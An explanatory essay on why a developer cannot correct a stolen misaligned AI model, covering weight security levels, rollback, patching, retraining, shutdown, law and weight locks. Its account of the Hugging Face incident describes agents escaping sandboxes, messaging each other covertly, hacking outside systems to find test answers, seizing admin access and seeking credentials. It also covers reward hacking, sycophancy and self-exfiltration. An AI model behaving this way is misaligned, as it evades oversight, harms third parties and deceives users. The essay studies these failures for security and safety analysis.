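# Why the theft of a misaligned AI model cannot be undone, and what this makes security worth

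## What are model weights, and what does it mean for alignment to be hard?

AI developers guard their most capable models to protect trade secrets and, increasingly, public safety. One safety concern is faults that are discovered late. A developer that finds a fault in a model can withdraw, patch, retrain or shut down the model, but these corrections work only on copies the developer controls, so they can't reach a stolen one. If the fault is minor, the thief may fix it or put up with it. But if the model pursues aims that nobody intended, and researchers don't yet know how to train such aims out, the thief may have no better remedy than the developer had, and the faulty model would continue to exist. How worrying this is depends a good deal on how hard it is to make capable models safe, and researchers disagree about that.

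### What a thief would get

An AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Engineers call those strengths weights. During training, a program feeds the network billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong, until the network writes code or answers questions well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

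*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing the most advanced ("frontier") models, points out that all this work ends up in what amounts to a single computer file. The American research organisation RAND estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the largest models had reached terabytes in size. A two-terabyte file fits on an ordinary hard drive and takes about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The copy works exactly as well as the original, which stays in place, so the owner may not notice anything. The file's size does help the defender somewhat, because an unusually large transfer is easier to spot or block. Some of the stronger measures on RAND's list limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

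To use the weights, a thief also needs the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of layers that the numbers fit into, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND thinks a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. It put the running cost in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million, which would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens at RAND's price. These figures are old, and newer models use many more tokens to reason through a task, but prices would still have to change by several orders of magnitude before modest use of a stolen model cost nearly as much as building one.

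An amateur would struggle to get the hardware to run a stolen model. Recent data-centre chips hold roughly 80 to 300 gigabytes of memory each, so a thief would need somewhere between seven and 25 of them just to load a two-terabyte model. A state or a well-funded criminal group can buy or rent that many. Serving the public at scale would take more, but a thief who wants the model for private use does not need to do that or compete with OpenAI on price. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he calls hastily written, doubts that even a state such as Russia has enough chips to compete on price.

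*Certified Safe* treats access to the weights as functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself. For using the model that seems about right, but it overstates what the thief can do when it comes to making another one. Weights reveal the architecture and, Banerjee argues, not much else about how the developer got there. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up to the study of weights, finds the developer's methods scattered across source code, documents, experimental systems and the heads of staff, with no single file to steal. Someone who takes only the weights has the product without the workshop. (Banerjee adds that anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of the methods as well.)

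### Misalignment and misuse

Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. They note that the intentions may be those of a developer, a user or a whole society. The developer's intentions are the useful standard when discussing theft, so a misaligned model here means one that pursues aims its developer did not intend and would not accept.

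A model can acquire such aims without anyone intending it. Developers train models against measurable stand-ins for what they want, and these may be poor ones. A model rewarded whenever a human rater approves of its answer may learn to produce answers that look right even when they are wrong. Researchers call this goal misspecification. In goal misgeneralisation, the model learns an aim that fits all its training examples but is wrong for situations that training didn't cover. Either fault can go undetected in testing. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes developers more likely to discover a problem only after release.

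Misuse differs from misalignment in that a person sets out to do harm and the model helps. The danger then depends on the holder, meaning anyone who has a copy, by right or by theft, so keeping the weights away from bad people solves most of the problem. A misaligned model has the same fault whoever holds it, and even a careful holder with good intentions may not know the fault is there.

Most of the writing on weight theft is about misuse. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), for instance, attributes Anthropic's concern about stolen weights to how easily a thief can remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. RAND likewise warns that a thief could abuse the model without restriction or monitoring. Those arguments hold whether or not alignment is hard. The argument from misalignment also assumes that the model has a fault that its developer would later want to correct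 and that a thief could not correct. A single theft can cause both kinds of harm. Neither is the same as loss of control, which is Bengio and colleagues' term for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. A stolen misaligned model might lead to loss of control, or it might do only limited damage.

### How hard alignment might be

Nobody knows how difficult it will be to build advanced AI systems that are reliably safe. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the essay *Core views on AI safety* in March 2023. The essay divides the range of possible difficulty, from very easy to impossible, into three scenarios.

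In the essay's optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are already largely sufficient for alignment. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and Constitutional AI, which replaces much of that rating with an AI's judgements against a written list of principles. Catastrophe from a safety failure is then very unlikely, and the main risks are misuse, automation and shifts in international power. Anthropic expected its alignment work in such a world to speed up the useful applications of AI, and said it might shift its efforts to those structural risks.

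In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort could avert it. Anthropic saw its main job in these scenarios as finding safe ways to train powerful systems and sharing those methods with others. In "medium-easy" scenarios, developers could make a lot of progress by iterating on techniques like Constitutional AI. In "medium-hard" ones, the most promising approach seemed to be mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network is computing by examining its internals.

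In the pessimistic scenarios, safety is essentially unsolvable. People cannot dictate values to a system broadly more capable than themselves, so they must not build or deploy very advanced AI systems. In that case, Anthropic proposed to gather evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent disaster and to sound the alarm, so that the world's institutions could act to prevent the development of dangerous systems. For a "near-pessimistic" world, the essay suggests putting great effort into safety research and halting AI progress in the meantime.

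For questions about theft, it helps to distinguish easy-alignment worlds, where known methods reliably make capable models safe, from hard-alignment worlds, where they do not. Anthropic's optimistic scenarios are easy worlds, its pessimistic ones are hard, and its intermediate ones can be either. Because the distinction depends on which methods people know, a world can start out hard and become easy once the research succeeds.

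It is hard for developers to tell which of these scenarios they are in. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until someone builds very powerful systems, and that the signs could be sudden and hard to spot. It concluded that developers should act as though they may be in a pessimistic scenario unless they have sufficient evidence that they are not. A developer deciding today how well to protect a model will therefore usually have to decide without knowing which scenario it is in. Anthropic's essay is a statement of the company's outlook, in which it considers a wide range of scenarios plausible but does not measure how likely each one is.

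### How copies get loose

A developer has custody of a model as long as it controls every machine that stores or runs a copy of the weights. Proliferation is the spread of copies to machines the developer doesn't control. A developer can cause this deliberately by publishing the weights for download, which makes the model open-weight. Copies can also spread against the developer's wishes in four ways.

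*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government would cope with AI-related threats, considers a scenario in which a country seeking superpower status steals a model's weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that stolen weights let an adversary replicate a model's capabilities without doing the research behind them, which could erase years of technological advantage. Banerjee thinks the most valuable models to steal are those a developer runs internally and has not yet released, because a lagging country could use one to speed up its own AI research. He also expects a state to keep its copy to itself because of the diplomatic consequences of being found out.

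Criminals may steal the weights to use or sell. Banerjee can imagine another country paying over $100 million for them, though he doubts they would sell for that much, since an open-weight model only a few months behind the frontier is free. Criminals may also bribe or extort staff to help them, and both tactics are among the 38 attack methods that RAND catalogued.

Someone, perhaps an employee or an activist who believes everyone should have the weights, may leak them to the public. RAND counted one such leak, arguably two, among the leading models of their time. A public leak increases the number of holders faster than any other route.

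Finally, a model might copy itself out, which researchers call self-exfiltration. Banerjee describes a misaligned system moving to an unmonitored cluster of computers to operate without its developer's constraints. In this case, the chance of losing the weights depends on whether the model is misaligned, because a misaligned model has a reason to leave. Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (2026), the French version of a Reuters story, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported their AI agents hacking into secured outside systems. Such hacking requires some of the same skills as self-exfiltration, though it is a different act.

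### RAND's security levels and the record of theft

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and defined five security levels for model weights, based on the attacker each level should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted "spray and pray" attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
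| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or opportunistic efforts | Weights kept only on servers, encrypted transfer, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through copy-resistant software, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on the rate of output, four independent layers |
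| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the world's most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND words its claims more cautiously for the highest security level. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, but that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not possible at the time. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

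Companies do not publish where they stand on this scale. In *Security*, an undated talk on the FAR.AI website, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. If that guess is roughly right, a determined intelligence agency would probably get past their defences. Bengio and colleagues also judge that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

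Yet Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is some evidence against the view that theft is easy and constant. It is weaker evidence about theft by states, because a state that had stolen a model would have strong reason to keep it secret. Many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Such attackers typically stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them.

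Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman for Silicon Valley and his party's senior member on the House select committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI at the end of September 2026. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their weights, and for an account of their defences. He wrote that the theft of an advanced model by a hostile non-state actor could endanger all of humanity. Alper reported that few cases of weight theft are known, a looser statement than that of Bengio and colleagues. She distinguished these cases from the many complaints about distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another's outputs without access to the weights. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, and even full answers to Khanna would cover only the attempts they had noticed.

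## How does a developer correct a faulty model that it still holds?

Withdrawal, patching, retraining and shutdown each depend on a different part of custody. A developer will usually combine several of them, starting with the quickest. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two such corrections, one from April 2025 and one from July 2026. These accounts deserve some caution because the company is describing its own mistakes, but they include dates and steps that developers rarely make public.

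### Withdrawal

Withdrawing a model means no longer letting people use it, usually while giving them another in its place. This is easy when the developer hosts the model. People who use OpenAI's ChatGPT have no copy of the weights. They send messages to servers that OpenAI controls, so OpenAI can withdraw a version by sending those messages to a different one. Users don't have to install anything or agree to the change.

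In April 2025, OpenAI corrected a faulty update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, by returning all users to the previous version. The update had made the model sycophantic, a fault that Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and on Monday it began the rollback, which took around 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. The rollback covered all of ChatGPT's users, whom OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts at 500 million a week.

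OpenAI could do this because it controlled the servers and had kept the previous version, which behaved better. A rollback is therefore a good remedy for a fault that a recent update introduced. It does much less for a fault that every recent version shares, which is a real possibility in a world where alignment is hard. The developer would then have to offer a much older and weaker model, or none.

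### Patching

A patch changes how a model behaves without changing its weights. Late on the Sunday, before starting the rollback, OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation. It says it did this to reduce much of the harm quickly. Developers can also add filters that block dangerous requests, restrict the tools a model can use, or have a second model review each risky action before the first takes it.

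Patches can make a large difference. After its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI measured how often they would attack computers outside their assigned task. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the models ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of a commercial product than in the bare set-up used for research tests. OpenAI describes some of these experiments as preliminary, and it has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its prototypes. Still, an effect of that size suggests that much of a model's safety in practice depends on things other than its weights.

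A patch works only while people run the model inside the developer's software. Users of a hosted service have to do so, and they all use the same current version, so a patch reaches everyone at once. However, the fault stays in the weights. If a model has aims its developer did not intend, a new system prompt may make it less likely to act on them, but it does not remove them. For that kind of fault, a patch is at best a temporary measure.

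### Retraining

A developer has to change the weights to remove the fault itself. OpenAI builds each version of a ChatGPT model from a base model, the network produced by the first and longest stage of training. Engineers fine-tune the base model on examples of good answers, some written by people and some by other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and a program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The choice of signals, and how much each one counts, shapes how the finished model behaves.

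This gave OpenAI a place to look for the cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy. For the April update, it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, combined with several other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback and test for sycophancy before future releases.

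A developer can do this kind of work only if it has the training pipeline: the base model, the training data, the reward signals and a record of what changed between versions. The base model is especially valuable because the developer can discard a bad round of later training without repeating the first stage. According to press reports in late September 2026, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal alignment tests, and kept the base model for further training. This plan is sensible if the fault came from the later training. If it came from the base model, OpenAI would have to train the fault out, and how reliably anyone can do that with a misaligned model is an open question.

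### Shutdown and the Hugging Face incident

Shutting a model down means stopping every running copy and all training that uses it, then locking the weights away. The developer therefore has to know where all the copies are. In July 2026, OpenAI had to find out how well it knew where its copies were.

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It ran them as agents, which can plan and act using software tools, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no direct access to the internet. They got out through flaws in a shared software service, which they also used to leave messages for one another. Then they broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. Most of the activity came from a research model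 that OpenAI had never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, played a smaller part. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an outside inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which counted about 1,200 agents involved in the unsanctioned activity.

OpenAI later published a technical report with a detailed chronology:

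| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents get onto the internet through the shared service; around this time an internal team sees some of what they are doing |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI rebuilds the shared service and restarts its hacking tests |
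| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and blocks the test from running |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked down the weights |
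| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more saved version from the same family |

Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's account, dates the start of the attack to 9 July, before the agents reached the production systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* shows that Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it went public on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI took another three days to discover that its own agents might be the attackers.

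Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC on 19 July, about five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In between, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The next day OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used to exchange messages. It also began rebuilding the cluster.

OpenAI then moved the research model's saved weights, known as checkpoints, into restricted storage, deleted the copies in their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had cut off research access to the model. The next day it found another checkpoint from the same family still in light use, six days after staff had reported everything shut down. The checkpoint did no known harm, but OpenAI had missed it at first despite searching its own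 systems with full access and help from the security firm CrowdStrike.

Nobody has publicly confirmed that all the weights stayed inside OpenAI. The chronology in the technical report includes no theft or copying of weights out of the company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that the company quarantined the main model's weights but does not say whether any had left, and neither does OpenAI's first disclosure. The outside inquiry covered only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI set for it, so it cannot show what happened on 19 July. It seems more likely than not that the weights stayed inside OpenAI, because the agents' main aim was to pass their test. But OpenAI found that some agents drifted from that aim and began to seek access and credentials that might be useful to the group, and agents also downloaded private source code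 from Hugging Face. If the weights did stay inside OpenAI, the models driving the agents kept running on machines that OpenAI controlled while the agents acted on other companies' computers, which is why OpenAI could stop them by stopping its own tests.

OpenAI also slowed down work on other models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. The reasons included the incident itself and the hacking abilities of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model. A developer can stop only its own training, so this correction also depends on having control of the training pipeline.

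### What the logs are for

After stopping the research model, OpenAI went back through millions of records of its models' training and test runs to find out why the model had misbehaved. These records included the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The company found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system had become more frequent during one of the training runs behind the research model. Training had rewarded these attempts. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to reach it, copied it and received a high score.

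The test itself had made things worse. Its 898 tasks included 198 (about 22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have been impossible. Yet these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The more an agent reasoned about a task it couldn't solve, the more likely it was to look for a way around the rules.

This diagnosis helped OpenAI choose what to retrain. It is expanding the use of graders that score how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. It is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. These changes may not work, but the company has evidence about what went wrong. A developer without the logs would have known that its model hacked Hugging Face, but little about the habits that led the model to do it.

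The logs can also help a developer discover the problem sooner. OpenAI already had software that monitored chains of thought, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too optimistic, since OpenAI improved its methods after learning exactly what to look for.

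### How late developers find faults

Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its standard evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. The sycophancy became clear two days after the rollout finished.

The research model's fault took longer to recognise. Sixty-eight days passed between the first message an agent left for others and the day OpenAI began stopping the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signals that the company missed or failed to act on in that time. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of them. An internal team had noticed some of the activity in May, but the leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know about the agents' messages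 or understand their significance.

The case of GPT-6.1 Astra went better for OpenAI, which reportedly shelved the model before release. But the weights existed before the tests that led to that decision, and a thief could have taken them in the meantime. A model kept internal can also be stolen before its faults are known. Anyone who had copied the research model's weights in June would have had a model with a serious fault that OpenAI had not yet recognised. Correction works only if the developer still has sole control of the weights when it understands the fault, and keeps that control until the repair is finished.

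Three cases from one company are too few to tell how often this happens. Developers also catch many faults during training, and OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the cheating methods it has seen its models use. But the faults in these cases were fairly conspicuous. Anyone chatting with GPT-4o could notice the flattery, and the agents caused so much traffic that they knocked out a server. If a model behaved well whenever it seemed to be under test, its fault could go unnoticed for much longer.

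### What the law assumes

Lawmakers have begun to let governments order companies that hold a model to correct it. Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. Recall comes from product law, where a manufacturer can ask for its goods back. A provider can comply by cutting off access to a model it hosts, but it has no comparable way to recall a stolen copy.

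California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, was more explicit about this limit. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", defined as halting the model's training and the operation of any copies or derivatives the developer controlled. A developer whose weights had been stolen could therefore have carried out a full shutdown while the thief's copy kept running.

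The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in a draft dated 13 July, takes a similar approach. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do any of these things, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The Secretary would also consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down or moving users to an earlier version, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A company under such an order would have to preserve the weights and usage records, which investigators would need in order to find the cause.

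The bill applies to a company that operates a model, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A spy agency that keeps a stolen model for its own use does not meet the last two conditions. The Secretary could revise these definitions, and would have to consider how companies make weights available, but an order would still need a recipient able to carry it out. The bill had not passed by 6 August, when its sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, urged Congress to finish it this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

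Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued export controls around June 2026 that temporarily cut off access to new models from Anthropic. The Kill Switch bill would extend such powers to emergencies in which a model escapes control, such as when it gains unauthorised access to its own weights. But the order would go to the company, which could shut down only the copies it still held.

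## Why can a developer not correct a stolen copy?

OpenAI could correct GPT-4o and its research model because it controlled the machines that ran them. A weights file on someone else's computer is just a list of numbers. It doesn't contact the developer, check for updates or stop working after a certain date. This is true whether or not the model is well aligned.

The developer loses its patches first, because a thief who copies only the weights leaves them behind. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review of safeguards for published models, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note that users can trivially disable filters and similar tools even when a developer ships them with the model. Unless the thief builds new safeguards, the stolen model runs in something like the bare set-up of OpenAI's research tests, where models were far more likely to attack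 outside computers.

Retraining doesn't help much either. The developer can repair its own copy and publish the new weights, or only the changes from the old ones. But whoever has the stolen copy would have to hear about the repair, trust it and install it, and a spy agency might reasonably suspect a trap.

A developer can withdraw a model only from hosts that comply. Casper and colleagues contrast GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back, with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop offering gpt-oss-120b, which would make it harder to find, but people who already have it could keep using and sharing it. In *Structured Access*, a chapter on how developers should release AI systems, Shevlane (2022) makes the broader point that whoever shares information cannot later revoke it, and that recipients can easily pass it on.

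Deleting most of the copies achieves little, because anyone with a remaining copy can make more. Suppose 400 people each hold a copy of the model, and investigators have a 99% chance of finding and deleting each one, independently of the others. The chance that they delete all 400 is 0.99 to the power of 400, or about 1.8%. In practice, they also would not know how many copies exist.

### What companies tried after a leak

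On 24 February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who requested access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, someone on the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package. BitTorrent users download a file in pieces from one another, so there is no central server for a company to shut down. Users soon also put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face.

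Meta did not deny the leak. It said some people had tried to get around its approval process, as Boughedda reported for Investing.com, and it began asking websites to remove the model. On Hugging Face, a staff member posting as osanseviero told users in *Legal issue(s)* that Meta had asked for one page to be taken down. The staff member also invited both sides to discuss it in public. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, cautioned users against uploading the weights, Vice reported.

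The clearest record of a takedown is Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which an agent sent to GitHub on 20 March. It named one repository, llama-dl. The agent had reviewed a sample of other users' copies of it and believed that all or most of them infringed Meta's rights in the same way, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. This is about as well as a takedown can work, and it worked because GitHub ran all 403 and chose to comply. Nobody could do the same for copies on private drives or copies moving over BitTorrent.

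Eleven weeks later, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta about the leak. They asked how the company was changing its policies now that the model was available without restraint (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release* quotes them as saying that such models, once released, "will always be available to bad actors".

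The French developer Mistral responded differently to its own leak. In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked version of an older model. He suggested on the model's page that the poster consider crediting Mistral, but didn't demand the model's removal. Such a watermark can identify a model, or even a single copy of it, which may help a developer trace a leak but doesn't recover the weights.

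Acting fast doesn't solve the problem either. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2 for download and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then, several people had downloaded it and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

These were all public releases or leaks, and none of the companies believed it was dealing with a dangerous model. They might have tried harder if they had. A spy agency that stole a model would probably make far fewer copies, but the developer might not know whom to write to, and the agency would have no reason to comply.

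### Locks that stop a thief running the model

Researchers have proposed several ways to lock weights so that the developer keeps some control after they leave its systems, but they designed most of these locks for models that a company distributes on purpose, for instance inside a phone or a car. Theft from the developer's own systems is harder to protect against because engineers there need copies that they can run and change. They also keep many saved versions, which are easy to lose track of, as OpenAI's shutdown showed. A lock on the finished model does not help if the thief takes an unlocked checkpoint from the research cluster.

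Encryption, the most familiar safeguard, scrambles the weights in storage and in transit, so a thief who steals the file without the key cannot use them. But ordinary chips cannot compute with scrambled numbers, so the operator has to unscramble the weights to run the model. A thief who breaks into the running machines may therefore get both the weights and the key.

Secure hardware is meant to close this gap by keeping the key and the unscrambled weights inside a protected chip. Hardware locking, as Casper and colleagues describe it, also ties a model to particular machines, so a copy won't run anywhere else. They think it could help with safety only in niche applications, because it requires specialised equipment that many developers could not afford. They are assessing published models, which people run on many kinds of machines. A large company running its own model in its own data centres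 is better placed to use such hardware, but the protection still depends on how well the chip resists an attacker, which may be a state.

Homomorphic encryption would do more, because it lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. A developer could hand out an encrypted model and remain the only one able to encrypt users' requests to it. Anyone holding the file, including a thief, would need the developer for every request, so the developer could withdraw the model by refusing. But Casper and colleagues report that existing systems can practically handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and the smallest LLaMA model had 7 billion.

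A developer can train a model to work well only when its input includes a secret key. Shevlane lists three studies of this method, and notes that the developer can store the key on trusted hardware and that the locked weights also resist fine-tuning. A time-limited software licence could, in theory, let the developer revoke access. Shevlane nevertheless calls control over locally run models an uphill struggle. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Users could find substitute code online.

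Another proposal is to split the model, keeping some layers on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server. Casper and colleagues say that attackers can easily reconstruct small missing portions, and that researchers don't yet know how much harder reconstruction becomes for large models. A thief inside the developer's network might also take both parts.

These locks work as well against misalignment as against misuse, because a model that nobody can run does no harm. But a thief who gets past the lock has the whole model, including its fault. The locks may also be less reliable against self-exfiltration than against an outside thief. A model trying to copy itself out could already be running on machines that have the key, or might take control of them, as OpenAI's agents took control of one of the company's research clusters.

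### Locks that stop a holder changing the model

Other locks let the holder run the model but try to prevent changes to it. One early design, MimosaNet, adds extra weights that don't affect performance unless they are changed. Fine-tuning the model changes them, and performance then changes dramatically. In another early method, the developer distills the model into a smaller, simpler one that is less suited to fine-tuning, and gives that one out instead.

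Researchers now put more effort into training that makes particular harmful abilities hard to recover. Some methods simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjust the model to withstand it. In circuit breaking, the developer trains small additions to the network so that harmful requests produce internal activity unrelated to the original, while harmless requests produce the same activity as before. The aim is to scramble whatever the network would have used to answer the harmful request.

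The results so far are poor. Developers of these methods often report that a model withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other teams test the methods, the best last only several hundred steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most make the job laborious. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

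Locks of this kind do nothing about a fault in the model's aims, because the thief can still run the model unchanged. They might even make the fault harder to repair. MimosaNet, for example, penalises any change to the weights, including a repair. The newer methods are more selective and might still allow a model's aims to be retrained, and present versions would not delay a competent holder for long. But if developers learned to make a model's behaviour very hard to change, and that behaviour later turned out to be wrong, the developer could return to a checkpoint from before the lock was applied, while a thief with only the finished weights could not. The concern that a lock could obstruct repair is an inference from how the locks work. The published tests measure resistance to harmful changes, not to the repair of a misaligned model.

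### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

The most promising results come from work done before there is a model to steal. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data so that the finished model would have little dangerous knowledge for an attacker to recover.

Their filter had two stages. A program first flagged every document that contained two or more terms from a list. A small language model, which the researchers had trained on labelled examples, then judged whether each flagged document was about the forbidden subjects. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set.

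They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. They measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version that never presents the options side by side. On that version, the models trained on filtered text did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

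Next, the researchers tried to put the knowledge back. In their main attack, they fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the forbidden subjects, which took roughly 10,000 steps and about 17 hours on two chips. They ran the same tests on models protected by circuit breaking.

| Attack | Filtered models | Unfiltered models with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text | No change | Protection rapidly failed |
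| Fine-tuning on the forbidden subjects | Substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps | Gave way much sooner |
| Supplying a passage that contains the answer | Answered well | Resisted |
| Fine-tuning and supplying a passage | Failed | Failed |

Combining the two defences helped against several attacks but failed against the last one. This failure matters because many models can now search the web, so a holder can supply the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone with a search tool could find the same text without the model, which limits how much the model adds. But a capable model might understand the text better than the person would. Casper and colleagues say that nobody has directly compared large models with and without the background knowledge on complex real tasks.

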